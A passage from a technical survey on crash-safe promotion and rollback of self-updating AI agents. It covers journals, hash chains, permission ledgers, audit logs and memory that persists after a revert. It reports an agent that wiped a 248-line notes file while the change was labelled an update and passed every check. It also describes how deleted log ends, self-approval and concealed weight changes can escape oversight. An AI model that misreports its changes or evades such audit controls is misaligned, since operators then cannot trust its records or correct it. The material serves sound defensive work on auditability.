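4. Rename the temporary file so that it replaces the old pointer.
5. Flush the directory that contains the pointer.
6. Add the completion entry and flush the journal again.

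The rename in the fourth operation is atomic on most modern file systems, so another program reads either the old pointer or the new one, never a mixture. If the old pointer were overwritten directly instead, a crash could leave it empty or only partly changed.

Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues (2014), in *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal*, show how easily experienced programmers get crash handling wrong. They recorded the file operations of 11 programs, including databases and the version-control system Git, worked out which states a crash could leave on the disk, and tested whether each program could recover. They found 60 weaknesses, including 12 that could lose data, 25 that could stop a program from opening, and 5 that could cause silent errors. In 27 cases, writes could reach the disk in the wrong order.

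One of their findings applies to the shop. In one common mode of the Linux file system ext3, data added to one file reached the disk before a later rename of another. In the same mode of its successor, ext4, the rename could reach the disk first unless the user turned on a special option. If the first file is the journal and the second is the pointer, a controller that worked on ext3 could fail on ext4. Even though it performs the steps in the right order, a power cut could leave the promotion on disk without the journal entry announcing it. Flushing the journal to disk before renaming the pointer prevents this. Git had a similar weakness, which could make all later commits to a project fail.

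The researchers assumed very little about what a file system guarantees, so some of the 60 weaknesses would appear only on an unusually unreliable one. On file systems in use at the time, 31 appeared on btrfs and 17 on ext4. These figures are from 2014, and the programs and file systems have changed since. The study is still strong evidence that a program can pass its ordinary tests and fail after a power cut.

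The authors advise programmers to use an established library such as SQLite, a small database that handles crash recovery itself. Their results support this advice: they found no weaknesses in SQLite's write-ahead mode and one in its older mode. The shop could keep both the journal and the pointer in one SQLite database and change them in a single transaction. The adapter file and the servers' memory would be outside that transaction, so the controller would still need to check hashes and reload the servers.

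### Half-written entries and outdated tests

A crash can also interrupt a write to the journal. On some file systems, the end of the file may then contain part of an entry, or even random data. Pillai and colleagues found that several programs checked their main data carefully but overlooked such garbage in their logs. The database LevelDB, for instance, could return an error when a user asked for an item whose log entry was damaged this way.

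The usual protection is a checksum, a short number that the program calculates from each entry and stores with it. When the program reads the entry back, it recalculates the checksum, and a mismatch means the entry is incomplete or damaged. *Aeon* (Arslan, 2026) uses this method in a memory system for agents. The system writes each new memory to a log with a checksum, flushes the log, and only then changes the copy in the computer's working memory. After a crash, it discards any half-written entry at the end of the log. Arslan measured an added delay of less than 1% per memory on one Apple computer. Flushing can be much slower on other hardware, but the shop promotes adapters so rarely that the delay would hardly matter.

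Recovery can safely discard a half-written final entry only because of the order of the writes. If that entry was the intention, the controller had not yet switched the pointer, because it was still waiting for the flush to finish. If it was the completion entry, the intention entry before it is intact, and recovery can proceed as after step 4. A damaged entry in the middle of the journal is more serious because an interrupted write would not normally cause it, so the program should stop and call for help.

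In a journal with one entry per line, recovery also has to end the broken line before adding another entry. Otherwise that entry would join the fragment, and the program would lose both.

The live version can also change while a candidate is being tested. Suppose the shop trains version 8 while a colleague prepares version 8b, and both beat version 7. The controller promotes version 8b first. Promoting version 8 next would replace version 8b without the two ever having been compared. The intention therefore records the parent's hash, `3f9a`, and the controller checks that the live version still has this hash immediately before switching the pointer. Here the check fails, so version 8 has to be tested again, against version 8b.

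The parent's hash should cover the whole live state. The controller can list the hashes of the adapter, prompts, rules and code in one file, called a manifest, and identify the version by the manifest's hash. A new prompt then counts as a new parent even if the adapter stays the same. The pointer can name the manifest, so that one rename switches all the parts at once.

The check and the switch must also happen without interruption. A rename replaces the pointer regardless of what it contains, so two controllers could both find version 7 and then switch one after the other. Joshi describes two ways to ensure that only one program writes to a log. A lock file identifies the program that is writing, but it can remain after that program crashes. A lease expires by itself, but the program has to check it at every write.

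### A hash chain and its missing end

A checksum detects accidents, but anyone who edits an entry can calculate a new checksum for it. A hash chain makes editing harder to hide by linking each entry to all the earlier ones. If $e_k$ is entry number $k$, $H$ is a cryptographic hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of data, then each entry's hash is

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1} \,\|\, e_k)$$

Suppose someone changes entry 30, which contains the gate results for an earlier version. The entry's hash no longer matches the one stored with it. If the person replaces the stored hash too, the link to entry 31 breaks, and repairing each link breaks the next one, up to the end of the journal. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such a chain to record how developers train, approve and deploy a model. The paper's checking program recomputes every hash and reports the first one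 that does not match.

Someone with full control of the journal can change an entry and recompute all the later hashes, producing a valid chain with a different final hash. *Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* (2026) explains, for a chained log in the ZFS file system, that each hash represents the whole sequence up to that point. A copy of the latest hash is therefore enough to detect a change anywhere in the chain, as long as the attacker can't alter that copy.

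A missing end is even harder to detect. If the journal has 54 entries and someone deletes the last two, the remaining 52 still form a perfect chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes an audit log for AI agents that design genetic sequences, notes that every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The checking program in *Audit Trails* examines only the log file, so it would accept the shortened journal. The paper presents the chain as evidence against deletion, which is correct for an entry deleted from the middle but not for entries deleted from the end.

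A secret key can stop an attacker from calculating new hashes, but not from deleting the log's last entries. *BioFirewall* therefore lets the checking program compare the log with a final hash and entry count kept elsewhere. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, lets operators copy its latest hash to storage that does not allow changes.

*Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance* (Blass and Noubir, 2017) describes an attack in which someone deletes the latest log entries and then crashes the machine, so that the log looks just as it might after a real power failure. At the shop, someone who had improperly approved version 8 could delete the record and blame the crash for the missing entries.

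To prevent this, the controller can send the latest hash and the number of entries to a separate machine after it flushes the intention and before it switches the pointer. If the outside copy gives a count of 53 and the journal has only 52 entries, someone has removed an entry or the disk has lost one that it reported as saved. If the journal has 54 entries and the outside count is 53, the crash may have come just before the controller sent its next message. The recovery program can accept the longer journal if its first 53 entries produce the hash in the outside copy.

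In *aiAuthZ*, an operator can delete private data without breaking the hash chain, because the hashes cover digests of the data instead of the data itself. The digests remain, so an auditor can still check that the decision took place and what its outcome was.

### The recovery procedure

The shop's recovery program starts by reading the end of the journal. It then hashes the live state and decides whether to complete the promotion, reverse it or put the system in quarantine. In the code below, `old` and `new` are the two hashes named in the intention:

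```text
block all new promotions
read the journal and ignore a half-written last entry

if another entry is damaged, or entries are missing:
    quarantine

last = latest intention, completion or cancellation
live = hash of the state named by the live pointer

if last is an intention to replace old with new:
    if live is neither old nor new:
        quarantine
    else if new is intact and still approved:
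        point to new, flush, journal completion      # complete
    else if old is intact:
        point to old, flush, journal cancellation    # reverse
    else:
        quarantine

else if live is not the version named in last:
    quarantine

tell every server to load the live version
allow new promotions
```

Here, quarantine stops the procedure, so the last two lines do not run. The servers stop sending replies, and promotions remain blocked until a person examines the system. The program should keep copies of the journal and the unexplained state, because an automatic repair could destroy the evidence. Until then, the shop could run the last version with a verified hash and have staff approve each reply.

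If the crash comes after step 4, the latest of these entries records the intention to replace `3f9a` with `c21e`, and the live hash is `c21e`. The program points to version 8 again, which changes nothing, then adds the completion entry and reloads the servers. If the power fails during this work, the next attempt starts from the same evidence and reaches the same result.

After a crash at step 3, the program could safely complete the promotion or cancel it. The operator should decide in advance which it will do. Completing it saves time, but after a long interruption the approval may have expired or the gate results may be out of date. An operator who withdraws approval has to store that decision permanently, or the program could resume the promotion after a second crash.

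A single "promoted" entry is not enough if the controller doesn't also record its intention before switching. If it switches to version 8 and crashes before writing the entry, the latest entry names version 7 but the live hash belongs to version 8. If it writes the entry first and crashes before switching, the entry names version 8 but the live hash belongs to version 7. Either mismatch could also mean that someone changed the pointer by hand, so the program has to quarantine a system that may be sound.

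If a version crashes the machine whenever it loads, each restart will complete the same promotion and cause another crash. To end this loop, the program needs an additional rule, such as recording each attempt in the journal and reversing the promotion after three. Joshi's harness similarly stops restarting its engine after three failures in a row and shows the last error.

### Old or new, but never a mixture

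*MMLA* (Zou and Donz, 2026) proposes a protocol for keeping a system's state consistent with its record. The design is for a learning system with a limited memory arranged in rows. To change a row, the system writes a new row and an audit record, and leaves the old row in place. It then builds a new root, a small record through which it can find all the current data. The root also identifies the matching position in the audit log. When everything is safely on disk, the system switches one selector from the old root to the new one.

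The new data and its audit record therefore become official in the same operation. The shop could do something similar by putting the hash of the intention in the live pointer, next to the hash of version 8's manifest. One rename would then change both the live version and the pointer's reference to the entry that authorised it. A separate completion entry would still be convenient for readers, but the system would not need it to determine which version was live.

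Zou and Donz prove an old-or-new theorem. After one crash during one change, recovery finds either the old data or the new data, complete and with its audit record. In the proof, if the crash comes before the switch, the selector still points to the old root, and all the old data is untouched. If the crash comes after the switch, the selector points to the new root, and everything that root refers to was already on disk. If the crash damages the selector itself, a checksum detects the damage and the system returns to the previous valid selector.

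The result depends on four assumptions: the program follows the protocol correctly, the storage doesn't report a write as safe before it is, the switch is atomic, and recovery accepts only roots that pass every check. The study by Pillai and colleagues shows that real programs often fail on exactly these points, so the theorem is better used as a list of requirements than as evidence that a particular system is safe.

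The theorem also covers only stored data, so a server that loaded version 7 before the switch can keep using it. Zou and Donz address a related problem in search indexes, which may still refer to old rows. Their system treats an index entry only as a hint and checks it against the current row before using it. Similarly, the shop's servers could compare their loaded hash with the live pointer before each email and reload if they differ. A server would then start each reply with the current version even if it had missed the message to reload.

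No qualified implementation of the protocol exists. Zou and Donz mark the storage part of their work as unvalidated because they did not test it on any file system or storage device. They plan to build one version and interrupt it at every point where it saves data or switches the root, including in runs with simulated damage to the selector. The version would fail the test if recovery ever produced a readable mixture of old and new data.

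## Crash tests of agent handovers and logs

The crash tests for Zou and Donz's protocol have not been run yet, but other researchers have run such tests on working software. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, tested how permissions pass from one version of an agent to the next. This handover is part of promotion, and a badly timed crash during it could cost money.

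### Two successors and one budget

In one example, a version of an agent is allowed to spend up to 100 units in total. It produces two successors. A gate that checks each successor separately accepts both and gives each the old version's permissions. Together they can now spend 200 units, although nobody approved more than 100.

Zhu and Wang's solution is a ledger, kept outside the agent, of which versions are live, what each may do and what each has spent. A program called a broker checks the ledger before it allows a payment or any other protected action. Successors divide what is left of the budget instead of each receiving a copy. If $B$ is the original budget, $S$ is everything that all versions have spent from it, and $r_i$ is the unspent budget of live version $i$, then the ledger enforces

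$$S + \sum_i r_i \leq B$$

If the old version has spent 25 of its 100 units, its two successors can share 75, for example as 40 and 35.

Permissions need similar treatment. One successor might have permission to read customers' addresses and the other to send files to outside partners. The broker checks each action as a whole, so if the action's description includes where the data came from, these two permissions together do not allow sending addresses to partners. In the prototype, only one live version at a time can also hold any given permission. The shop could still try version 8 on a few customers by creating two successors, one with version 7's files and one with version 8's, but only one of them could have permission to pay refunds.

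### A crash between two switches

If the controller promotes version 8 by granting its permissions in one step and removing version 7's in another, a crash between the two steps leaves both versions able to pay refunds. At the shop, a server with version 7 still in memory might refund a customer while the other server, running version 8, reads a second email from the same customer and pays again. If the controller removes version 7's permissions first, a crash between the steps leaves neither version able to pay.

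Zhu and Wang make both changes in one transaction:

1. The ledger reserves version 7's unspent budget for version 8. From this point, the broker refuses new payments by version 7, so the reserved amount cannot shrink.
2. The ledger checks that version 7 is still live, that nobody has revoked its permissions, and that the reservation and the approval both name exactly this version 8.
3. In a single commit, the ledger disables version 7 permanently, activates version 8 and uses up the reservation.

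The broker and the ledger handle payments and promotions in a single sequence, so no payment can take place during the commit. The commit gives version 8 its permissions and removes all of version 7's. A server that missed the reload message can still write emails as version 7, but the broker refuses its payments.

If a crash happens after the first step, version 7 stays live, but the reservation stops it from making new payments until someone completes the promotion or cancels the reservation. The prototype has no timer to release the reservation automatically.

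### Rollback without a new budget

Suppose version 8 spends 90 of the 100 units and then starts refunding the wrong customers, so the operator restores version 7's files. If the operator also restored version 7's original permissions, version 7 could spend another 100 units, and every such rollback would renew the budget.

Zhu and Wang therefore treat the restored files as a new version. A version's identity combines a hash of its contents with a serial number that the ledger never reuses. The restored agent becomes version 9, although its contents match version 7's. It needs a new approval, and it can receive at most the 10 units that version 8 had left. Zhu and Wang tested this accounting rule with an ordinary handover, in which one version used 90 of 100 tokens and its successor could use only the remaining 10.

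Revoked permissions don't return either. Each version carries a list of its ancestors, and the broker refuses any version with a revoked ancestor, even if that version was offline during the revocation. In an emergency, an operator normally has no need to revoke version 8, because an ordinary rollback already disables it. Revoking version 8 first would make that rollback impossible, because a revoked version can't hand over to a successor. Revoking it after the rollback would also disable version 9, because version 8 is its ancestor. If someone has revoked version 8, an authority independent of the agent has to issue a new grant, which starts a new line of versions.

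### What Zhu and Wang tested

In the crash test, Zhu and Wang killed the process at 16 points while it saved one handover to disk, such as just before and after it flushed or renamed a file. After every restart, the state was complete and exactly one version was live. This was the old version after 12 of the crashes and the new version after the other four.

Another test had two successors compete to replace the same version. Five either-or choices about the order of commands give $2^5 = 32$ orderings. One successor won in every ordering, and the broker refused a late request from the old version.

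These results are good evidence that the method of saving a handover works when a program crashes. They don't cover a power cut, because the operating system kept running. All 16 points are within a single file replacement, so the test did not interrupt a revocation or the division of a budget. The commands in the 32 orderings ran one at a time, so the test doesn't cover commands that arrive at the same time.

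The ledger made the correct decision in all 32 cases of a separate test, allowing 14 actions and refusing 18. A simpler rule, which compares each successor separately with the old version's limits, got 29 right. One of its three mistakes was to let successors copy a budget. Zhu and Wang chose the cases themselves, so three in 32 is not an estimate of how often the simpler rule would fail in practice.

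They also wrote an independent program to check the records. It rejected all 28 records in which they had changed a fact and then recalculated the surrounding hashes. The hashes matched, but each altered record broke a rule, for instance because the budget no longer added up. A false record that followed every rule could still pass.

Zhu and Wang tried the ledger with existing software by writing code to connect it to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites itself. Their code used that system's editing tool to make one change chosen in advance, then started the edited copy as a new process. The broker activated the copy and rejected the original's next request. Zhu and Wang did not run the loop in which the agent proposes and tests its own changes. A second trial gave the same result with OurArk, a system that creates new agents from a parent's files. Neither trial measured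 whether the new version was better at its work.

### What the ledger has to assume

Zhu and Wang prove that the ledger's limits hold under ten assumptions. The most demanding is that every protected action passes through the broker. If version 7 has the password to the shop's payment account, it can pay refunds directly, and disabling that version in the ledger does not stop the refunds.

The ledger must also be trustworthy and never lose an entry. Restoring it from yesterday's backup would give the agent back the money it spent today and reactivate the versions disabled today.

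The prototype leaves some of the work to its users. It identifies a version by eight items, including its code, its skills and its choice of model, but has no separate item for prompts or adapter weights. The shop would have to add both, or a version with a changed adapter could keep the old identity. The prototype also requires the approver and the proposer to be under different control, but it doesn't verify who is sending a command, so an agent that could send commands in the approver's name could approve its own proposal.

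### 81,033 kills and one platform

In *Janus*, Arslan (2026) tested how well one log survives crashes. Janus records an agent's actions, such as loan payouts, in a signed hash chain. It stores each proposed action and the decision about it before the action may go ahead. If the action goes through Janus's proxy, the proxy holds it until the record is safely stored. If a program uses Janus's Python library instead, nothing forces it to obey a refusal, so the library doesn't give the complete control that Zhu and Wang assume.

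In the first crash test, Arslan killed the coordinating process at every transition in 14 scenarios. The scenarios included a refused action, a failed attempt to undo an earlier step, two tasks competing for the same resource, and an approval that missed its deadline. The test involved 144 kills in one setup and 81 in another that ran through Janus's background service. After each restart, the task ended as it would have without the crash.

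In the second test, Arslan killed the log-writing process 81,033 times over 72 hours, about once every 3.2 seconds. None of the kills caused an integrity violation. If the kills were independent, the chance of damage from one such kill would be below about 1 in 27,000, with 95% confidence. But Arslan ran the whole test on one Apple laptop and has not repeated it on Linux, which most servers use. This test also left the operating system running.

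An undamaged log can still contain a wrong decision. Arslan found that Janus kept the details of a request in memory while it waited for approval. If Janus restarted before the answer arrived, the approval counted for whatever the agent proposed next. Even without a restart, an agent could request approval for a payment of 100 and then change the amount to 1,000,000. Each log entry was valid on its own, so the audit found nothing wrong, and Janus had already passed all its own checks. Arslan's first fix tied each approval to the exact proposal. Later reviews found five ways around it, which a second fix closed.

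The shop could have the same problem if a manager approved "version 8" by name. After a crash, that approval might cover a retrained version 8 that no gate had tested. The approval should therefore specify the hash, `c21e`.

### The lost write

Arslan also tested a failover, in which a second copy of the log takes over when the main one fails. Both copies were on the same computer. Arslan killed the main copy while it was receiving entries, and the second copy accepted its first new entry 185 milliseconds later. But one of the 40 entries that the main copy had confirmed as saved was missing. The remaining log still passed verification, because a hash chain stays valid when entries are missing from its end. This single drill shows that a confirmed entry can disappear, but not how often that happens.

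If the shop kept its promotion journal this way, the damage would depend on which entry disappeared:

| Lost entry | What the recovery program finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a gate test | One test fewer than the evaluator began | A candidate may get an extra attempt from the error budget |
| Intention to promote version 8, after the pointer has switched | The journal names version 7 and the pointer names version 8 | The program puts the system in quarantine |
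| Completion of the promotion | The intention, and a pointer to version 8 | The program adds the completion entry again, and no harm is done |
| Withdrawal of version 8's approval, before the pointer has switched | An unfinished promotion that still looks approved | The program may promote a version that the operator had stopped |

A lost withdrawal is the most dangerous of these because nothing looks wrong. In Zhu and Wang's ledger, losing the record of a payment would likewise return spent money to the budget, and losing the record of a handover would make the disabled version active again.

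The usual remedy is to confirm an entry only after both copies have saved it. The short delay this adds hardly matters for a few promotions a day, but promotions have to wait whenever the second copy is unavailable. A copy of the latest hash kept outside the system would at least reveal the loss, and Janus's checking program can already compare a log with such a copy. Arslan has designed a way to publish these hashes automatically but has not built it.

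### Actions with an unknown outcome

Even if no entry is lost, a crash can come after an action starts and before its result reaches the log. Joshi studied this problem in a private desktop harness and labelled each requirement for a harness by the strength of its evidence. Of the 83 requirements, 56 are "tested", meaning that a test in Joshi's harness passed. Another 12 are "believed", because they rest on reasoning, a single observation or incomplete tests. The other 15 are "open", which means that they are unresolved or that Joshi found them to be false in the harness. Crash recovery has requirements of all three kinds:

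| Requirement | Status |
|---|---|
| Log an action with side effects before starting it, and log its result before showing it | Tested |
| After a kill, give every action one result, which may be "outcome unknown", or wait for a person to resolve it | Tested |
| Skip a half-written last entry without losing any complete one | Believed |
| Mark an action that never started as "not run" | Open |

The last requirement is still open because, after a crash, the harness gives an action that never started the same "outcome unknown" label as one that may have finished. This mistake is safer than labeling a finished action as never started. If the action was a refund, the agent has to check the payment record before trying again, but the label doesn't lead it to assume wrongly that the customer wasn't paid.

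Joshi also killed the harness four seconds into a 30-second command and then resumed the session. In all three runs, the log contained the command, the harness told the model that the outcome was unknown, and the command had stopped when the harness was killed. Three runs are weak evidence, because a method that fails 60% of the time would still pass all three about 6% of the time.

An ordinary stop caused a worse failure than the crash. When Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a command, the harness reported the command as aborted, but the command kept running and finished in all three runs. In another run, a command with a three-second limit finished after the harness had reported that it timed out. If the command were merging an adapter, the journal could list the merge as cancelled while the model's file was still changing. A controller should therefore confirm that the process has ended before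 recording a cancellation, and hash the file again before anything uses it.

Joshi then applied a 30-item checklist to the harness. Of the 30 items, 11 held, 14 did not and 5 were not tested. An item failed if any tested part of it failed, which partly explains why these results look worse than those for the 56 tested requirements. Joshi built the harness, wrote the checklist and did the scoring alone, which makes the items that held less convincing. The failures are still specific and useful to anyone building a similar system.

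### Proofs about a log with one writer

Eisenach and colleagues rely on proofs instead of crash tests. They wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved three properties of the component that writes an agent's log:

- At most one call to the language model is open at a time.
- The component starts each action that the log requires only once.
- When the agent restarts after a crash, it closes unfinished work exactly as it would after an ordinary interruption.

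Because of the third property, L3M doesn't need a separate recovery procedure. It uses the same code for every interruption. In many programs, recovery code runs only after a crash, so mistakes in it can go unnoticed for years.

L3M enforces its limit of one writer per log by letting a process add entries only if the log still ends where that process expects. A second writer gets an error. The shop's controller could use the same kind of check when versions 8 and 8b compete to replace version 7.

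The proofs apply to a model of the log-writing component and don't extend to the services it calls. If L3M requests a refund from a payment service and crashes before recording the response, the log can't show whether the customer was paid. The service has to recognise a repeated request or report what happened to the first one. Janus gives each action an identifier that could prevent repeats, but its proxy doesn't pass the identifier on, so a crash during delivery can cause the action to happen twice.

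Eisenach and colleagues measured how many command-line tasks an agent could complete with different tools and levels of review, but they report no crash tests.

### The missing test of a learned update

None of the four studies interrupted the promotion of an update that an agent had learned from experience. Zhu and Wang came closest, because they tested the replacement of one version by another, but their test code chose the Darwin Gödel Machine edit in advance. The other three deal with general agent logs:

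| System | What it records | How its developers tested or proved recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Wang's ledger | Which version may act, and its remaining budget | Killed a process at 16 points in one handover |
| Janus | Proposed actions, approvals and results | Killed processes at every transition and for 72 hours, and ran a failover drill |
| Joshi's harness | Messages, tool calls and results | Killed the harness at fixed points in scripted sessions |
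| L3M | Messages, model calls, tool calls and results | Proved properties of the log-writing component |

L3M offers a way to promote a learned update. One agent can study the logs of others and propose changes to the prompt files they share, but only a person can publish the changes. Eisenach and colleagues do not report any measured improvement from this process or any test of a crash during publication.

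A direct test would train version 8, put it through its gates and cut the power after each of the six steps of its promotion. After each restart, the testers would compare the journal with the live pointer, the adapter loaded on each server and the remaining budget.

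## When undoing a recorded change does not restore the old behaviour

Even when the journal matches the live state exactly, an operator can misjudge how the agent will behave after a rollback, because the rollback may not remove what the agent wrote to memory. Suppose version 8 of the shop's adapter runs for a week, and in that time the agent writes 40 notes to its memory. One of them says that customers with late parcels get a full refund without an order number. The operator then rolls back to version 7. The rollback switches the live pointer but leaves the notes in place. When the next customer complains about a late parcel, version 7 reads the note and offers the refund.

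The journal correctly lists version 7 as live, and the hashes of the adapter, prompts, rules and code all match. But the agent behaves differently than version 7 did a week earlier because its memory has changed.

### Five layers that can change

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, offers a framework for this problem. It divides an agent into five layers, listed here from the most visible to the least:

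1. **Self-narrative** is the written description of the agent's role and character. A reviewer can read it, compare versions and restore an old one.
2. **Memory** is also readable, but a reviewer can't tell how strongly a note will influence later decisions.
3. **Post-training alignment** is the training that shapes a model's habits, such as what it refuses to do. Reviewers can observe it only through behaviour.
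4. **Pretraining** gives the model its general knowledge and abilities. It too shows only in behaviour.
5. **Weight modification** covers adapters and other weight changes that result from the agent's own activity. These are the hardest to interpret.

Changes spread between layers. A new self-description affects what the agent notices and stores, and its stored notes may later become training data. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem: the longer a change has been live, the less an operator can undo by restoring the visible layer. The framework's main claim is that self-modification becomes dangerous when it reaches layers the agent's overseers cannot observe. Reviews should therefore be frequent enough to keep up with the deepest layer that is changing. If the shop's agent writes notes every hour, a monthly review of its prompts is too slow.

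Tallam also gives a formula for how hard a layer is to oversee:

$$g = \frac{\mu\, c\,(1-r)}{o + 0.05}$$

Here $\mu$ is how often the layer changes, $c$ is how strongly it affects the rest of the agent, $r$ is how easily an operator can reverse it, and $o$ is how easily a reviewer can observe it. Each runs from 0 to 1. Self-narrative scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and weight modification 0.90. Tallam chose the inputs as illustrations, so the scores reflect a judgement and are not evidence for it.

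### What remained after a revert

Tallam tested the ratchet on an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The agent's original self-description included an instruction to give careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty. An edited version instead included an instruction to give short, decisive answers with few caveats. While the edited version was active, the agent repeatedly encountered user preferences for speed and confidence, and chose which of these interactions to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory.

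The agent answered five workplace questions with incomplete information, such as whether to release a security patch. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers:

| Self-description | Stored memory | Strength of the edited style | Match with the current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | No | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Yes | 5.4 | 3.6 |

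The hysteresis ratio is the share of the shift that remains after the revert:

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

About two thirds of the change in behaviour remained after the agent's original description was restored. The experiment used only five hand-written tasks and one model family, with a model as the judge. It also does not establish the cause. The stored interactions showed that users wanted quick, confident answers, so the restored agent may have been following its users' wishes. An agent that kept the original description throughout might have stored the same preferences and changed in the same way, but Tallam did not test one.

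Tallam's second experiment collected 240 answers from GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks. It replaced the judge with numerical measures of how far each answer had moved from the original agent's. On the measure of meaning, the average ratios were 0.78 and 0.80. But the memory was a fixed list of 50 general technical questions and answers that did not depend on the edited description, so the restored agent had the same input as a never-edited agent given the same list. The high ratios show that something made the answers differ from the original ones, but not that any of the edit survived. Tallam accepts that the experiment can't identify memory as the cause, and plans a larger one that also clears the memory.

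In *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that used another model's predictions to decide which chemical compounds needed laboratory tests for heart risk. Faulty graphics processors had silently corrupted some predictions, which changed the agent's decision in 39 of 102 requests. Replacing the prediction file after the agent had read it recovered none of these decisions. The researchers then restored the agent's state from before it read the file, including its conversation history, variables and derived files, and gave it correct predictions. This recovered all 39 decisions and left the other 63 unchanged.

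The experiment concerned faulty data within a task rather than a learned update, but it is still strong evidence that correcting a source does not correct the conclusions an agent has already drawn from it. The full restoration added about 29,000 tokens per request to the 44,000 that the agent had already used on the faulty predictions.

### What a full reversal has to cover

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting state. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents. One type of system restores the conversation, memory and pending steps but not the agent's working files or running programs.

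To return the shop's agent to its condition before version 8, the journal has to identify each of these:

| Part | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The exact version, or a hash of the weights | A supplier changes a hosted model but keeps its name |
| Adapter | Its hash | The operator restores the wrong file |
| Prompts, rules and code | Their hashes | An instruction added for version 8 stays active |
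| Memory | A snapshot from before the promotion, and the writer of each later note | Version 7 follows version 8's notes |
| Summaries, indexes and skills | The notes behind each one | A deleted note survives in a summary |
| Tools | Their versions, settings and permissions | Version 7 calls a tool that now works differently |
| Server cache | The session it belongs to | The server reuses calculations from discarded text |

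The last row concerns the cache of intermediate results that a model server keeps to avoid processing the same text twice. In tests reported in *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026), a cache left over from a discarded branch of a conversation changed 25 of 63 decisions, and rebuilding the cache reduced that number to zero. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, therefore recommend that each rollback record link the restored files, conversation and memory to a particular cache, and list the outside effects that had already taken place.

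Restoring the memory snapshot from before version 8 removes all 40 notes, including useful ones, such as a courier's new delivery days. Staff could instead remove only the suspect notes, but they would need a record of which version of the agent wrote each one. *MemShift* (2026) mentions a memory format, MIF, that stores this information. With such labels, staff could review version 8's notes and keep the good ones.

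Labels on the notes are not enough if a nightly program summarises the notes, because the summary may name that program as its writer. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) describes how summaries, saved outputs and skills can stay in use after their source is gone. Chen and colleagues argue that a rollback has to follow all such descendants. In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a model could recover deleted information from a derived copy. Deleting every descendant as well stopped this, but the test had a complete record of which item came from which. If the shop has also trained version 9 on the notes, their influence is in that version's weights, where nobody can delete it separately.

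Some effects are outside the agent. The shop can hold refunds in a queue until a check has passed, but *Planarian* (2026) points out that this method cannot undo an effect the system has already released. Staff then have to compensate, for example by asking a customer to return the money. For that they need a list of the payments and promises that version 8 made.

Letting version 7 redo the week's work could make things worse. *ACRFence* (2026) found that agents make different tool calls after a restore, and that these calls can get past checks for duplicates. If version 7 words a refund request differently, the payment service may treat it as new and pay twice. Zhu and Wang treat the restored agent as a new version without its old permissions, which limits how much it can spend but does not identify the duplicate.

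### Logging a model that keeps learning

The shop promotes adapters one at a time, so an operator can name the version to restore. A model that updates its weights continuously in production has no such obvious stopping points. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, proposes a log for such models. It is intended for firms whose rules assume that the model in use is the one a validator approved. It works as follows:

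1. Before launch, the firm and the validator agree on a fixed set of reference inputs and save the approved model's output probabilities for each.
2. After every update, the system runs the reference inputs again. It measures the KL divergence, $\delta_t$, between the model's outputs before and after the update.
3. It adds the new weights, $W_t$, and the batch of training data, $B_t$, to a hash chain:

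$$h_t = H\bigl(W_t \,\|\, h_{t-1} \,\|\, H(B_t)\bigr)$$

4. When the divergences since the last log entry add up to more than a set limit, the system sends a new entry to an append-only store.

Each entry has six fields: the hash, the time, the total behavioural change so far, a measure of how actively the model is learning, an estimate of its distance from the approved versions, and an alarm score. The alarm score is a running total:

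$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + \delta_t - \kappa)$$

A running score rises when updates change behaviour by more than an allowance, $\kappa$, and otherwise falls back towards zero. A first threshold triggers 24 hours of parallel testing, and a higher one requires a person's approval.

The number of journal entries depends on how much the model changes. In simulations of 500 updates, a frozen model produced no entries, a slow-learning one produced 29 and a fast-learning one produced 128. Nagaraj bases the trigger for an entry on behaviour because the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. In one test, one weight change altered the outputs about 2.3 times as much as another of the same size.

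A validator could use this log to see when behaviour changed and roughly how fast. If the firm supplies stored weights and training data, the validator could also confirm that they match the record. But the log doesn't show which answers changed, and the firm still has to keep copies of any version it may want to restore.

The total behavioural change adds up the changes between successive versions, so it doesn't show how far the current model is from the approved one. A model that changes and then changes back has a large total even if it behaves as it did at first. The total can also be too low, because for small updates KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Ten equal steps in one direction therefore add up to only about a tenth of the divergence between the first and last versions. To check a rollback, the validator should compare the restored model's outputs directly with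 the saved outputs.

Nagaraj tested the system on a classifier with 24 weights and 80 reference inputs. The test confirms that the formulas work as intended, but it does not show that the log would be practical for a language model, where every update would require running the reference inputs again. Nagaraj also proves that logging alone cannot detect every small change that the model's owner wants to hide.

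### An agent that overwrote its own notes

A complete history helps only once someone notices the damage. In *Silent Corruption*, Bob (2026), an AI agent that runs dozens of sessions a day, gives a first-hand account of a case from April 2026. Bob keeps a file of scored ideas for future work. One session tried to add a test result to the file but replaced all 248 lines with a single bullet point. The change passed every automatic check and was described as an update.

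The agent's news reader treated old ideas as new, the agent had no ranked ideas to turn to when its other tasks were blocked, and later sessions started without the agent's strategic plans. Bob did not notice until hours later, when the news reader listed 20 items as new and none as already known.

The file was under Git, which keeps earlier versions, so Bob recovered the old text and added the new result in about ten minutes. The agent's journal was unaffected because its rules allow only additions. Bob suggests blocking any change that removes more than half of such a file. This rule would have blocked the mistake, but not the shop's refund note, which only adds a line.

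### Comparing hashes and testing behaviour

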